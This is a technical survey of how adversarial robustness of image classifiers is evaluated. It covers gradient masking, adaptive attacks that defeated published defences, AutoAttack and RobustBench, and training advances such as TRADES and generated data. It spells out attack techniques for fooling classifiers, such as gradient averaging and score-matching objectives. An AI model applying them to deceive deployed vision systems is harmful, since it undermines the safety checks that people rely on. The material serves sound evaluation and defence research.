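This lowered accuracy from 32.8% to zero, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the altered image ten times out of ten. Against stochastic activation pruning, which switches off neurons at random, averaging ten gradients per step was enough to reduce CIFAR-10 accuracy to 0%. Its designers had tested it only against attacks that took a single gradient step.

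Other defences run a long computation before classifying, typically a loop that moves the image towards something more like the training data. Differentiating through such a loop means multiplying many factors together. If each of 100 repetitions shrinks the gradient by a tenth, about 0.003% of it is left at the end, and if each one enlarges it by a tenth, it grows almost 14,000-fold. The attacker can avoid the loop g by reparameterisation, which means writing the image as x = h(z), where h produces only images that the loop leaves unchanged:

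g(h(z)) = h(z)

The classifier's answer on such an image doesn't depend on the loop, so the attacker searches over z and differentiates f(h(z)) directly.

Defense-GAN was the attackers' only partial success. It cleans an MNIST digit by replacing it with the nearest image that a generator network can produce. Athalye and colleagues searched the generator's outputs and found images close to the original digit that the classifier mislabelled. A perfect cleaning step would leave these images unchanged, so the idea behind the defence doesn't work. The actual cleaning step is a rough search that alters them, which makes the attack fail. A second attack, using BPDA, succeeded 45% of the time. PixelDefend works on nearly the same principle, and BPDA alone reduced its accuracy under attack from a claimed 46% to 9%.

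The two defences that did not rely on masking were both forms of adversarial training. The network of Mądry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at the same budget, and Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims made for it. Cascade adversarial training also performed about as its designers had claimed, but they had claimed only 16% accuracy at half the budget, where the method of Mądry and colleagues gives over 70%. Adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained classifier gave no extra robustness. The method of Mądry and colleagues, the simplest of the nine defences, was therefore the only one that remained highly robust under the later attacks.

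### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that should make a tester suspect gradient masking, because none of them should occur if the attack is working properly.

1. One-step attacks find more errors than iterative ones.
2. Black-box attacks find more errors than white-box ones.
3. An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some images.
4. Random sampling, with 100,000 or more points per image, finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
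5. A larger budget does not produce more errors.

The published evaluation of thermometer encoding already showed the second sign. The designers' white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, but adversarial examples they had built on a different network reduced it to 67%, which was reason enough to doubt the 80% figure.

The 2019 guide by Carlini and colleagues recommends routine checks for such signs. Testers should plot accuracy against the maximum perturbation size, continuing until accuracy falls to the level of guessing. They should also double the number of attack steps to confirm that the extra steps don't make the attack more successful. The test should include at least one attack that uses no gradients and one that sees only the predicted label. Transfer attacks should use a substitute model as similar as possible to the target. If a new attack fails, testers should try it on a defence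 already known to be broken before trusting the result, since attacks often fail because of fixable mistakes in how they are applied.

The guide also recommends reporting results for each image. Suppose one attack fools the classifier on 30% of the images and a second fools it on a different 30%. Accuracy is 70% under either attack alone, but an attacker can use whichever works on each image, so the robust accuracy is at most 40%. Per-image results also expose gradient masking that averages hide, because a gradient-free attack should rarely succeed on an image where a gradient attack fails.

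Publishing a defence's code and trained model saves other researchers a lot of time when they test it. For their ICLR 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as attacking them.

Carlini and colleagues warn against using the list to decide whether a defence works, and call its items "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some completely ineffective defences to satisfy every item, and note that some of the strongest defences known at the time, including adversarial training with PGD, did not. Many researchers still began to use the five signs as a test, reasoning that a defence with none of them could not be masking gradients.

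Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, give a counterexample. Parametric Noise Injection adds random noise to a network's weights or internal values, with an amount that the network learns during adversarial training. Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes at a budget of 4/255, with and without the noise:

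| Network | PGD, 10 steps | Same, averaging 25 gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 50.94% | – |
| With noise | 60.60% | 44.50% |

The noise seems to add almost ten points of robustness under ordinary PGD, but when the attacker averages over the noise, the noisy network is more than six points worse than the plain one. The same reversal appeared under PGD for every variant tested, including those on a transformer.

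Popovic and colleagues rely on the defence's original paper for the claim that it shows none of the five signs; they didn't repeat those checks on their own networks. Still, such a defence could plausibly pass them. The noise makes each gradient less accurate but still useful, so more steps and larger budgets still help the attack, and black-box attacks still do worse than white-box ones. The five signs detect attacks that have failed badly, and the noise had only weakened this one. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding gradient averaging to the checks, but concede that this may not cover every case.

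### Attacks designed for one defence

An adaptive attack is one that the tester designs after studying the particular defence. Almost no evaluations included one in 2017, and about a third did in 2018. By 2020 nearly all did, but Tramèr and colleagues still defeated all thirteen defences they chose from recent ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS conferences. In twelve cases the designers acknowledged that the attacks worked, and in the other they didn't reply.

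Tramèr and colleagues picked the thirteen defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result is not an estimate of how many published defences fail. But they reported results for every defence they selected, and they used only techniques already in the literature, so the defences' designers could have run the same attacks.

One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, masks gradients on purpose. In each layer it keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which values are kept, and the loss jumps. Tramèr and colleagues plotted the loss near a test image and found flat stretches separated by jumps, all within a change of 0.1%. The gradient describes only the current flat stretch, not what lies beyond the next jump.

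The designers had reported 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when they combined the defence with adversarial training. They had also run transfer attacks, which they considered the strongest kind of black-box attack. But transfer attacks usually succeed less than half of the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50%. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image at each step, which smooths out the jumps and recovers the overall slope. After 100 steps, accuracy was 0.16%. The attack needs about two million gradient computations per image, which is a lot, but it shows that the adversarial examples still existed. The defence had also removed nearly all the robustness that adversarial training normally gives.

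Gradients were not the main difficulty in attacking *The Odds are Odd*, which tries to detect adversarial examples rather than classify them correctly. It adds random noise to the input and measures how much the gap between the predicted class's score and each other class's score changes. It flags the input as suspicious if the scores shift a lot towards another class. Tramèr and colleagues split this shift into two parts, one that is large when noise often changes the prediction and one that is large when the network is unusually confident.

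The standard attacks failed because the detector catches both kinds of image they produce. PGD raises the loss as far as it can, which makes the network far more confident in the wrong label than it is in the label of an ordinary image. Attacks that look for the smallest harmful change stop just over the decision boundary, where noise easily changes the prediction back. The designers also tried PGD with averaging over the noise, but it still maximised the same loss, so it still produced images that the network classified with excessive confidence.

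Tramèr and colleagues changed the objective. They took an ordinary image x_t from another class and used PGD to make the scores z of the altered image x′ match those of x_t, by minimising

‖z(x′) − z(x_t)‖²

The altered image then looks ordinary to the detector in both respects. The designers had claimed that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks at a budget of 8/255. It caught 17% of score-matching attacks with one source of noise and 10% with ten. When the new objective also averaged over the noise, the detector caught none, fewer than the unmodified images it rejects by mistake.

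This failure is in some ways more awkward for testers than masking. Even a perfect optimiser would not have fixed the original attack, because the attack was maximising the wrong objective. Tramèr and colleagues found the same fault in several of the other evaluations, where a higher loss did not mean a more successful attack.

They concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences. *AutoAdvExBench*, a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and others, tests a version of this claim by asking language-model agents to break defences on their own, using the defences' code. The agents did much better on defences written as teaching exercises than on the code that researchers had actually released. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from working with real research code, as well as from knowing the attacks. Agents have improved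 a great deal since then, so the 2025 results are a poor guide to what current agents can do.

### Masking in training runs and in purification

Adversarial training can produce masking, even when it uses PGD. TRADES is a popular variant of adversarial training with an adjustable weight on robustness. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) reports that it sometimes produces models whose accuracy under PGD is disproportionately high compared with their accuracy under AutoAttack, a stronger fixed suite of attacks. Masking would produce a gap like this.

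Gradient masking that appears in only some training runs is harder to guard against than a flawed design, because the same sound method can produce a robust model in one run and a masked one in the next. Choosing the run with the highest PGD accuracy increases the risk of picking a masked model, because masking inflates that accuracy.

Diffusion purification, the modern successor to PixelDefend, adds noise to the input, removes the noise in many small steps with an image-generating model, and classifies the result. An attacker therefore faces randomness and a long chain of computation. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis and colleagues re-evaluated this kind of defence with correct gradients and repeated sampling, and found it much less robust than it had appeared in earlier tests.

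A randomised classifier can be right on one run and wrong on the next, so a test that runs each altered image only once will miss the effect of repeated attempts. An attacker can resubmit the same image until the classifier gets it wrong. In an extreme case, one of the thirteen defences that Tramèr and colleagues examined, a generative classifier, mislabelled even unmodified MNIST images 5% to 10% of the time. At 5% per attempt, the chance of at least one error in 20 attempts is 64%.

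### Checking a defence from 2026

Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026), in *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, propose a defence called Oscillatory Predictive Learning. Its units are oscillators, each holding a direction on a circle. They start in random directions, and neighbouring oscillators pull one another towards agreement over several steps. The network first learns to predict one altered view of an image from another, then learns to classify in the ordinary way. It never trains on adversarial examples, and Habibi and colleagues report that training it took 1/358 as much computation as training a leading adversarially trained model.

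On CIFAR-10, the network classifies 86.81% of unmodified images correctly. Habibi and colleagues report 76.63% robust accuracy at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using the version of AutoAttack for randomised models and averaging 20 gradients per step. They say that this beats the best comparable figure for a randomised defence, 71.29% for a diffusion purifier, by 5.34 points. The evaluation is more careful than most of those above, and it includes several tests for masking. Set against the five warning signs, it looks like this:

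| Check | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Iterative attacks beat one-step attacks | No one-step attack; accuracy falls from 79.80% at 10 PGD steps to 76.10% at 100 |
| White-box attacks beat black-box attacks | Square Attack, which uses no gradients, leaves 81.81%, but transfer from a ResNet-50 leaves 70.59% |
| Unlimited changes always succeed | No result |
| Random sampling finds nothing extra | Only average accuracy under Gaussian noise |
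| Larger budgets cause more errors | No sweep over budgets |

The important result is that a transfer attack, which never used the defended network, did about six points better than an attack with full access to it. Habibi and colleagues cite as reassuring that Square Attack, a black-box attack, did worse than the full-access attack, and they describe the opposite order as a classic sign of masking. Their transfer attack produced that opposite order. They partly concede the point, and say that stronger adaptive attacks may reduce the figure further.

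If an image counts as robust only when it survives every attack, the network's robust accuracy is at most 70.59%, and probably somewhat lower. That removes its claimed lead over the diffusion purifier, whose own figure is doubtful after the work of Kassis and colleagues. The Square Attack result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Carlini and colleagues noted that randomised models were the most common cause of failure in gradient-free attacks.

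A version of the oscillator network with fixed starting directions and slightly different training settings still scored 76.81%, so randomness alone probably doesn't explain the result. Accuracy also falls steadily as PGD takes more steps, which suggests that the gradients carry some information. But the noise-injection defence that Popovic and colleagues studied had useful gradients too, and thermometer encoding's accuracy fell from 80% to 67% under a transfer attack and then to 30% under an attack built for it. The oscillator network may do much better than that, but the published tests can't show whether it does, because none of them targets the oscillators.

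Such an attack would not need new techniques. One option is to average the gradient over a neighbourhood of the image, as Tramèr and colleagues did with k-Winners-Take-All. Another is to build adversarial examples on a version of the network that gives each oscillator four dimensions instead of two, and try them on the two-dimensional version. When Habibi and colleagues made that change, accuracy on unmodified images rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. They take this as evidence that two-dimensional oscillators hold the representation steady in a way that the more flexible ones can't, but the two-dimensional version could also merely have worse gradients. Transferring examples from the four-dimensional network, where gradient attacks plainly work, would help to separate the two explanations, and that network is a much closer substitute for the target than a ResNet-50 is.

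## How is a standardised robustness evaluation run?

A standardised evaluation runs the same attacks, with the same settings, on every classifier. Designing a separate attack for each defence takes a lot of expert time and makes the results hard to compare. The usual standardised evaluation for images is AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks that Croce and Hein (2020) introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. AutoAttack is also the main test behind a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) describe in *RobustBench*.

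Croce and Hein wanted a test that nobody has to tune by hand. Carlini and colleagues had published guidelines for testing defences, but researchers who tried to follow them could still produce poor evaluations.

### What goes wrong with plain PGD

Plain PGD moves every pixel value by the same fixed amount at each step, and the tester has to choose that amount. A large step overshoots peaks in the loss, and a small one covers little of the permitted region. The best step size differs between classifiers, so a PGD score partly reflects how well the tester tuned the attack.

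Running PGD for longer doesn't make up for a poor step size, so the number of steps doesn't reliably indicate how strong an attack is. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, on networks trained with PGD and with TRADES. The loss soon stopped rising except at extremely small step sizes, which gave no better results in the end.

The cross-entropy loss causes a separate problem. Write z for the network's scores, p for the probabilities it computes from them and y for the correct class. The input gradient is then

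∇ₓCE = −(1 − p_y)·∇ₓz_y + Σ_(i≠y) p_i·∇ₓz_i

If the network gives the correct label a probability close to 1, then 1 − p_y and every other p_i are close to zero, and so is the gradient. The scale of the scores alone can cause this. Suppose a network gives three classes scores of 5, 3 and 1, so the first class has a probability of about 87%. Multiplying all the scores by 100 doesn't change the classifier's decisions, but it reduces the probability of the second class to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which is too small for the single-precision numbers that most networks use. The computer stores it as zero, the gradient vanishes, and PGD has no direction to move in.

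In a CIFAR-10 network that Atzmon and colleagues published in 2019, nearly every entry of the input gradient was zero. When Croce and Hein divided the network's scores by a constant, which left its decisions unchanged, PGD found far more errors.

### Auto-PGD

The first part of AutoAttack is a version of PGD that sets its own step size. It works as follows.

1. Start with a step size of 2ε, the full width of each pixel value's permitted range.
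2. At each step, add three quarters of the new gradient step to one quarter of the previous move.
3. At fixed checkpoints, halve the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss. Also halve it if the highest loss found so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, unless the step size already changed there.
4. After each halving, go back to the image with the highest loss so far and continue from it.

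In a run of 100 steps, the checkpoints fall at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. With a budget of 8/255, the step size starts at 16/255, which lets the attack cross the whole permitted region. If the first four checkpoints all halve the step size, it is 1/255 after step 70, and the attack makes small adjustments around the best image it has found. The tester chooses only the number of steps. In a longer run, the early search lasts longer, so the loss rises more slowly but ends up higher.

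Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with six versions of ordinary PGD on 43 networks trained to resist ℓ∞ changes. The six versions used three step sizes, each with and without momentum (the carry-over from the previous move in step 2). With cross-entropy, Auto-PGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks. Most of the other 11 were defences that mask gradients, and on these a step size of 2ε always worked best. PGD with steps that large is close to a random search, which probably explains why it did well where gradients were unhelpful.

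### A loss that ignores scale

The second part of AutoAttack replaces cross-entropy with the difference of logits ratio, or DLR (logits are the network's scores):

DLR = −(z_y − max_(i≠y) z_i) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) is the highest score and z_(3) the third highest. The numerator is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the other classes. The loss lies between −1 and 0 when the predicted label is right and is positive when it is wrong, so an attack has succeeded whenever it raises the loss above zero.

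With scores of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = −0.5. Multiplying the scores by 100 gives −200/400, which is still −0.5 because the factor cancels. Adding a constant to every score also leaves the loss unchanged, since both parts of the fraction are differences. Dividing by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores also steers the attack towards images where one rival class scores nearly as high as the correct one.

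The loss made more difference than the step-size rule. With cross-entropy, the best fixed-step version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% across the 43 networks, and Auto-PGD left 54.00%. Switching Auto-PGD to the DLR loss reduced this to 48.53%. A plain margin loss, which uses only the numerator of DLR, gave 49.46%. On individual networks, the plain margin loss did up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better.

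AutoAttack uses a targeted form of the loss, which aims at one wrong class t at a time:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

The denominator has to change because the original one could cancel the numerator. If the correct class had the highest logit and the target the third highest, the numerator and denominator would both equal z_(1) − z_(3), and the loss would be stuck at −1 with no gradient. The attack makes a separate 100-step run at each of the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image (on CIFAR-10, all the wrong classes). On colour images, the targeted attack beat the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons, by up to 12.5 points, even though the untargeted attack had five restarts.

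### FAB and Square Attack

The other two attacks already existed, and Croce and Hein chose them because they work differently. FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, searches for the smallest change to the input that alters the predicted label, whereas PGD raises the loss within a fixed limit on the size of the change. FAB treats the boundary between the correct class and a target class as flat and steps towards it. It uses gradients of the class scores, so it can work where the gradient of the loss has vanished.

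Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps a change only if it moves the network's scores closer to a misclassification. AutoAttack limits it to 5,000 queries per image. It is usually weaker than the gradient attacks on colour photographs, but it still works on a network whose gradients are useless to an attacker.

This table gives the share of test images that four networks still classified correctly under each attack. DLR stands for the targeted version.

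| Network | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Auto-PGD, DLR | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry et al., CIFAR-10 | 44.75% | 44.28% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% | 47.04% |
| Atzmon et al., CIFAR-10 | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% | 43.17% |
| k-Winners-Take-All, CIFAR-10 | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% | 52.4% |
| Mądry et al., MNIST | 90.57% | 90.57% | 93.69% | 88.56% | 88.50% | 89.62% |

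On the network by Atzmon and colleagues, changing the attack's loss function lowers accuracy by more than 38 points. On k-Winners-Take-All, a defence whose loss changes abruptly, FAB fails on every image, but Square Attack finds most of the defence's errors. The targeted DLR attack was the most dependable across all the deterministic networks in the study. It was always less than 12 points behind the best of the four attacks, whereas the cross-entropy attack was 89 points behind in its worst case.

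### Counting the survivors

AutoAttack runs the four attacks in order, each on the images the earlier ones failed to break. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly before any attack. If the first attack breaks 250 of these, 650 remain. The second breaks 30, leaving 620, the third breaks one, leaving 619, and the fourth breaks none. The robust accuracy is 619 of 1,000, or 61.9%. Dividing by the 900 images classified correctly at the start would give 68.8%, so it is worth checking which total a paper uses.

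The order of the attacks does not change the final count, but it does affect how much each attack seems to add. The third attack in this example might have broken 270 images on its own and added only one to the count because earlier attacks had already broken the other 269.

The *RobustBench* software package, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, includes a small demonstration. Before any attack, a robust network labels 46 of 50 CIFAR-10 images correctly. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy makes it mislabel 19 of those, and a second run with the DLR loss adds one more, leaving 26 correct, or 52%. Ordinary PGD had left 58% correct. On the full 10,000 test images, the same network scores 59.53% under all four attacks. The difference comes from the small sample, since the standard error with 50 images is about 7 points. With 10,000 images it is about half a point, so two networks whose scores differ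 by a few tenths of a point may be equally robust.

### The 2020 re-evaluation

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers, mostly from leading conferences. They used the original networks where they could get them and otherwise retrained them from the published code. Of the 49 deterministic networks, 48 scored lower than their designers had reported. Thirteen fell by more than 10 points, and 8 of those fell by more than 30. About half of the networks lost less than 4 points. Only one scored higher than reported, by 0.03 points, and its designers had used 180 restarts of 200 steps each to get their figure.

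All nine randomised networks also scored lower, seven of them by more than 10 points. The attack averages 20 gradients at each step for these networks and leaves out FAB, because FAB's images lie so close to the decision boundary that a little randomness can restore the right label.

Without any tuning, AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network from 47.04% to 44.04% and did slightly better than the best attack in the public challenge. On MNIST, the best challenge entry later beat AutoAttack by half a percentage point.

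The drops in accuracy changed the ranking of the defences. One defence had a reported accuracy of 68.7%, far above that of the Madry et al. (2018) defence, but fell to 36.45%, well below it, when re-evaluated. The most robust networks were all trained with variants of adversarial training or fine-tuned versions of it.

One MNIST network allows a rare check on AutoAttack itself, because its designers also proved a lower bound on its robust accuracy. The network's reported accuracy under attack was 96.38%. AutoAttack reduced this to 93.96%, and the proven lower bound is 93.32%, so AutoAttack overestimated the true robust accuracy by at most 0.64 points. This is only one network, and it was trained in a way designed to make the proof possible, so the error could well be larger on others.

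### How RobustBench works

RobustBench applies AutoAttack at fixed budgets. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the budgets are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. For ImageNet, the ℓ∞ budget is 4/255. A new entry needs a public paper describing the method, and its designers must share the trained weights with the organisers, though not necessarily with the public. The organisers then run the test themselves. They can temporarily list a network using its designers' own AutoAttack results, but they mark it as unverified and may remove it if they never receive the weights. They also label entries that used extra training data, because it gives a clear advantage.

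Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of defence:

- classifiers whose input gradients are zero almost everywhere, such as those that round their inputs;
- classifiers with any randomness in their computation;
- classifiers that run an optimisation loop on each input, as Defense-GAN does.

Croce and colleagues argue that the defences their leaderboard excludes usually make gradient attacks harder without adding much robustness, and that no standard attack works reliably on all of them. The rules also exclude some sound methods, including randomised classifiers with a mathematical proof of robustness. Croce and colleagues admit that this may bias the leaderboard and say they will relax the rules when a reliable standard test exists. Until then, randomised defences such as diffusion purification can't appear on it, however well they work.

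A network can satisfy all three rules and still score too high. On k-Winners-Take-All, Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points after the three gradient attacks had finished, a common sign of gradient masking. Running Square Attack 30 times instead of once lowered the measured accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the score by more than 0.2 points. In the example with 1,000 images, three successes by Square Attack would have triggered the warning. When the leaderboard had about 120 entries, k-Winners-Take-All was the only one with this warning.

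The organisers also accept results from outside attacks, including adaptive ones, and list the lowest known accuracy next to the AutoAttack figure. An earlier project, RobustML, relied entirely on volunteers to attack published defences, but they didn't do so often enough to keep it up to date. For the leading entries in 2021, outside attacks barely lowered the measured accuracy. One network's accuracy fell from 66.58% to 66.56% and another's from 64.64% to 64.58%.

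It is less clear how active the leaderboard still is. Version 1.1.1 of the software package lists 76 CIFAR-10 networks for the ℓ∞ budget, and neither that list nor the one for ImageNet includes a paper from 2025 or 2026. The project's latest news item dates from May 2022. Croce and colleagues note that the full leaderboard has a few more entries than the package, so it may include newer papers. The top of the package's list probably reflects the state of the field in 2024 and may not be the current record.

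### Attacks that found lower scores

Later attacks have beaten AutoAttack, usually by very little. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) tested nearly 50 networks and found lower robust accuracy than AutoAttack did on every one. The average difference was 0.1 percentage points, and in the main results it ranged from 0.02 to 0.46.

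Adaptive Auto Attack, by Liu and colleagues, builds on the method of Tashiro and colleagues, which picks starting points that push the network's scores in random directions. Adaptive Auto Attack records which directions led to errors in the first run and favours them in later runs. For some networks, the best start was to raise the score of the correct class, the opposite of what an attacker ultimately wants. Liu and colleagues suspect gradient masking in those cases. Before each restart, the attack also drops the images with the lowest loss, starting with none and eventually dropping 97%, to focus on those that seem close to being misclassified. The dropped images count as correctly classified, so the result is still an upper bound on robust accuracy.

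Adaptive Auto Attack needs much less computation than AutoAttack. On one large CIFAR-10 network, it used 4.5 million forward passes, while AutoAttack used 51 million. AutoAttack failed to break about 6,600 images, and Square Attack used all 5,000 of its queries on each of them, for a total of 33 million passes. So most of AutoAttack's computation on a robust network goes to Square Attack, which rarely breaks any images there and mainly serves as a check for gradient masking that Adaptive Auto Attack lacks.

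Liu, Peng and Tang (2022), in *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles*, used a program to assemble the suite. The program starts with an empty suite and repeatedly adds the attack and number of steps that break the most additional images per step. They proved that a suite built this way breaks at least 63% as many images as the best possible suite with the same number of steps. The proof covers only the network and images used to build the suite, so they also tested the suites on other networks. They built one suite for each norm on an older adversarially trained network, then ran them unchanged on 45 leading defences and found the lowest accuracy known at the time for 29 of them. On the first ten CIFAR-10 networks in their ℓ∞ results, the suite lowered accuracy by 0.01 to 0.09 points more than AutoAttack did.

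A difference of 0.1 points is ten images out of 10,000, so AutoAttack seems to find nearly all the errors that these newer attacks find in adversarially trained networks. But they could all miss the same errors, because the newer attacks also follow gradients and use similar losses, and the automatic suites are built partly from AutoAttack's components.

Croce and colleagues promised to adopt any new attack that needs no tuning and consistently beats AutoAttack with similar compute. Adaptive Auto Attack seems to qualify, but the package still uses AutoAttack. Switching would require retesting every entry to change scores by about a tenth of a point.

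### Can a fixed suite be trusted?

Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences and concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. The organisers of RobustBench think a fixed suite of attacks can be accurate for most classifiers, provided that the rules exclude those that are hard to evaluate. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because most defences that need an adaptive attack violate one of the three rules.

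k-Winners-Take-All is the hard case, since it breaks none of them. AutoAttack left it with 18.50%, but the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed for it left almost nothing (they may have used a different network with the same defence). The standard test was right that the reported figure was far too high, but someone reading only the AutoAttack score would have credited the defence with robustness that it didn't have.

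Designers can also tune a defence to a fixed test. The code for AutoAttack is public, its settings never change, and everyone uses the same CIFAR-10 test images. A designer can run it on many versions of a defence and publish the best result, which favours versions that happen to resist these four attacks as well as versions that are more robust. RobustBench accepts outside attacks partly for this reason. The 2022 suites improved only slightly on AutoAttack, which suggests that the leading entries of that time were not badly overfitted to it, though a defence tuned against all gradient attacks could have passed the newer suites too.

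Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack as "the minimal test for any new defense" and never claimed that it was the strongest possible attack. It works well as a minimum because it would have corrected nearly every inflated figure in their study without any expert effort. A low score is conclusive, but a high score is much weaker evidence of robustness if the defence is unlike the networks on which AutoAttack has worked well, as with the oscillator network from 2026.

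## How robust are the best classifiers now, and at what cost?

The 2018 CIFAR-10 network of Madry and colleagues has a robust accuracy of 44.04% under AutoAttack. The best network on the RobustBench leaderboard reaches 73.71% at the same ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It also classifies 93.68% of unmodified images correctly, compared with 87.14% for the 2018 network. Roughly a third of the gain in robustness came from changes to the training objective and schedule, and most of the rest came from more training images and larger networks.

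### The TRADES loss

A classifier can fail on an attacked image in two ways. It may already mislabel the original, or it may label the original correctly but have a decision boundary within the attacker's reach. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, call the rates of these failures the natural error and the boundary error. No image can fail in both ways, so

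robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The 2018 method trains only on altered images, so it can't give more weight to one kind of error than to the other. TRADES, the method that Zhang and colleagues derived from this sum, has a separate term for each:

min_θ E[ L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max_(δ∈S) L(f(x), f(x + δ)) ]

Here f(x) is the network's output on the original image. The first term is the ordinary training loss. The second penalises the network when its output on an altered image differs from its output on the original, whether or not either output is correct. The trade-off parameter 1/λ, which later papers usually call β, sets the weight of this penalty.

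The inner search still uses PGD, but to find the change to the image that moves the output furthest from f(x). It has to start from a slightly displaced image because, at the original, the difference is at its minimum of zero and the gradient is therefore also zero.

Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small network, on CIFAR-10 with different values of the parameter:

| 1/λ | Unmodified | PGD, 20 steps |
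|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Going from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robustness by 18. Going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by another 5.3 points and raises robustness by only 6. On MNIST, at a budget of 0.1, the whole sweep lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point.

A wide network trained with TRADES at 1/λ = 6 had 56.61% accuracy under 20-step PGD, compared with 47.04% for Madry et al.'s network. Some TRADES runs mask gradients, so PGD scores for TRADES need checking, but this network still had 53.08% accuracy under AutoAttack.

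### Robust overfitting

Much of this lead came from stopping training at the right moment. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) repeated the 2018 training on CIFAR-10 and tracked accuracy on test images under 10-step PGD. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates. It then dropped to 48.6% by the end of training, even though the loss on the attacked training images kept falling.

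Rice and colleagues call this robust overfitting and found it on every image dataset they tried. On CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes, robust accuracy fell from 28.1% at its peak to 21.4%. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Ordinary training rarely causes such drops, so people had usually trained for as long as they could.

The remedy is early stopping, or keeping the weights from the point where robust accuracy was highest. With early stopping, plain PGD training reached 56.8%, about the same as the 56.6% that Zhang and colleagues had reported for TRADES. When Rice and colleagues trained TRADES to the end, its robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. So TRADES had looked much better than PGD training largely because the TRADES network was stopped early and the PGD network was trained too long.

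Rice and colleagues used the test images to choose when to stop training for these figures, which makes the results look slightly better than they should. A separate validation set avoids this. They also tried penalising large weights, blanking out patches of the training images, and blending images in pairs, but none of these beat early stopping alone. Only training on additional unlabelled images did, although its results varied a lot from one pass through the data to the next.

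### More images and larger networks

Researchers already had a theoretical reason to expect more data to help. Schmidt and colleagues argued in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robust classification can need far more examples than ordinary classification. In one of their simple models, where each class is a cloud of points, a single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, but the number needed for a robust one grows with the number of input values.

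Labelled photographs are expensive, but the second term of the TRADES loss doesn't use labels. Carmon and colleagues (2019) took unlabelled photographs from outside CIFAR-10, used an ordinary classifier to guess their labels, and trained a robust network on these photographs and CIFAR-10 together. Its robust accuracy on the leaderboard is 59.53%.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, instead used images generated by a diffusion model, the same kind of image generator that diffusion purification uses. Training on these images raised the record by 4.58 points on CIFAR-10, to 70.69%, and by 8.03 points on CIFAR-100, to 42.67%.

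This is a bit surprising, since the generator was trained only on CIFAR-10's training images. The likely explanation is that the classifier trains on tens of millions of different images, each only a few times, so it is much less likely to overfit to any of them.

Larger networks are also more robust. RobustBench lists four networks from a single 2021 paper, all trained with 1 million generated images. The smallest, an 18-layer network, has a robust accuracy of 56.66%. Wide networks with 28, 70 and 106 layers reach 60.73%, 64.20% and 64.58%, so going from 70 to 106 layers added only 0.38 percentage points.

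Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, combined both approaches to reach 73.71%. The main steps on CIFAR-10, all measured with AutoAttack, were:

| Training | Extra images | Unmodified | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD (2018) | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES (2019) | None | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| PGD, stopped early (2020) | None | 85.34% | 53.42% |
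| Unlabelled photographs (2019) | Real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| Diffusion images (2023) | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Diffusion images, larger network (2024) | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

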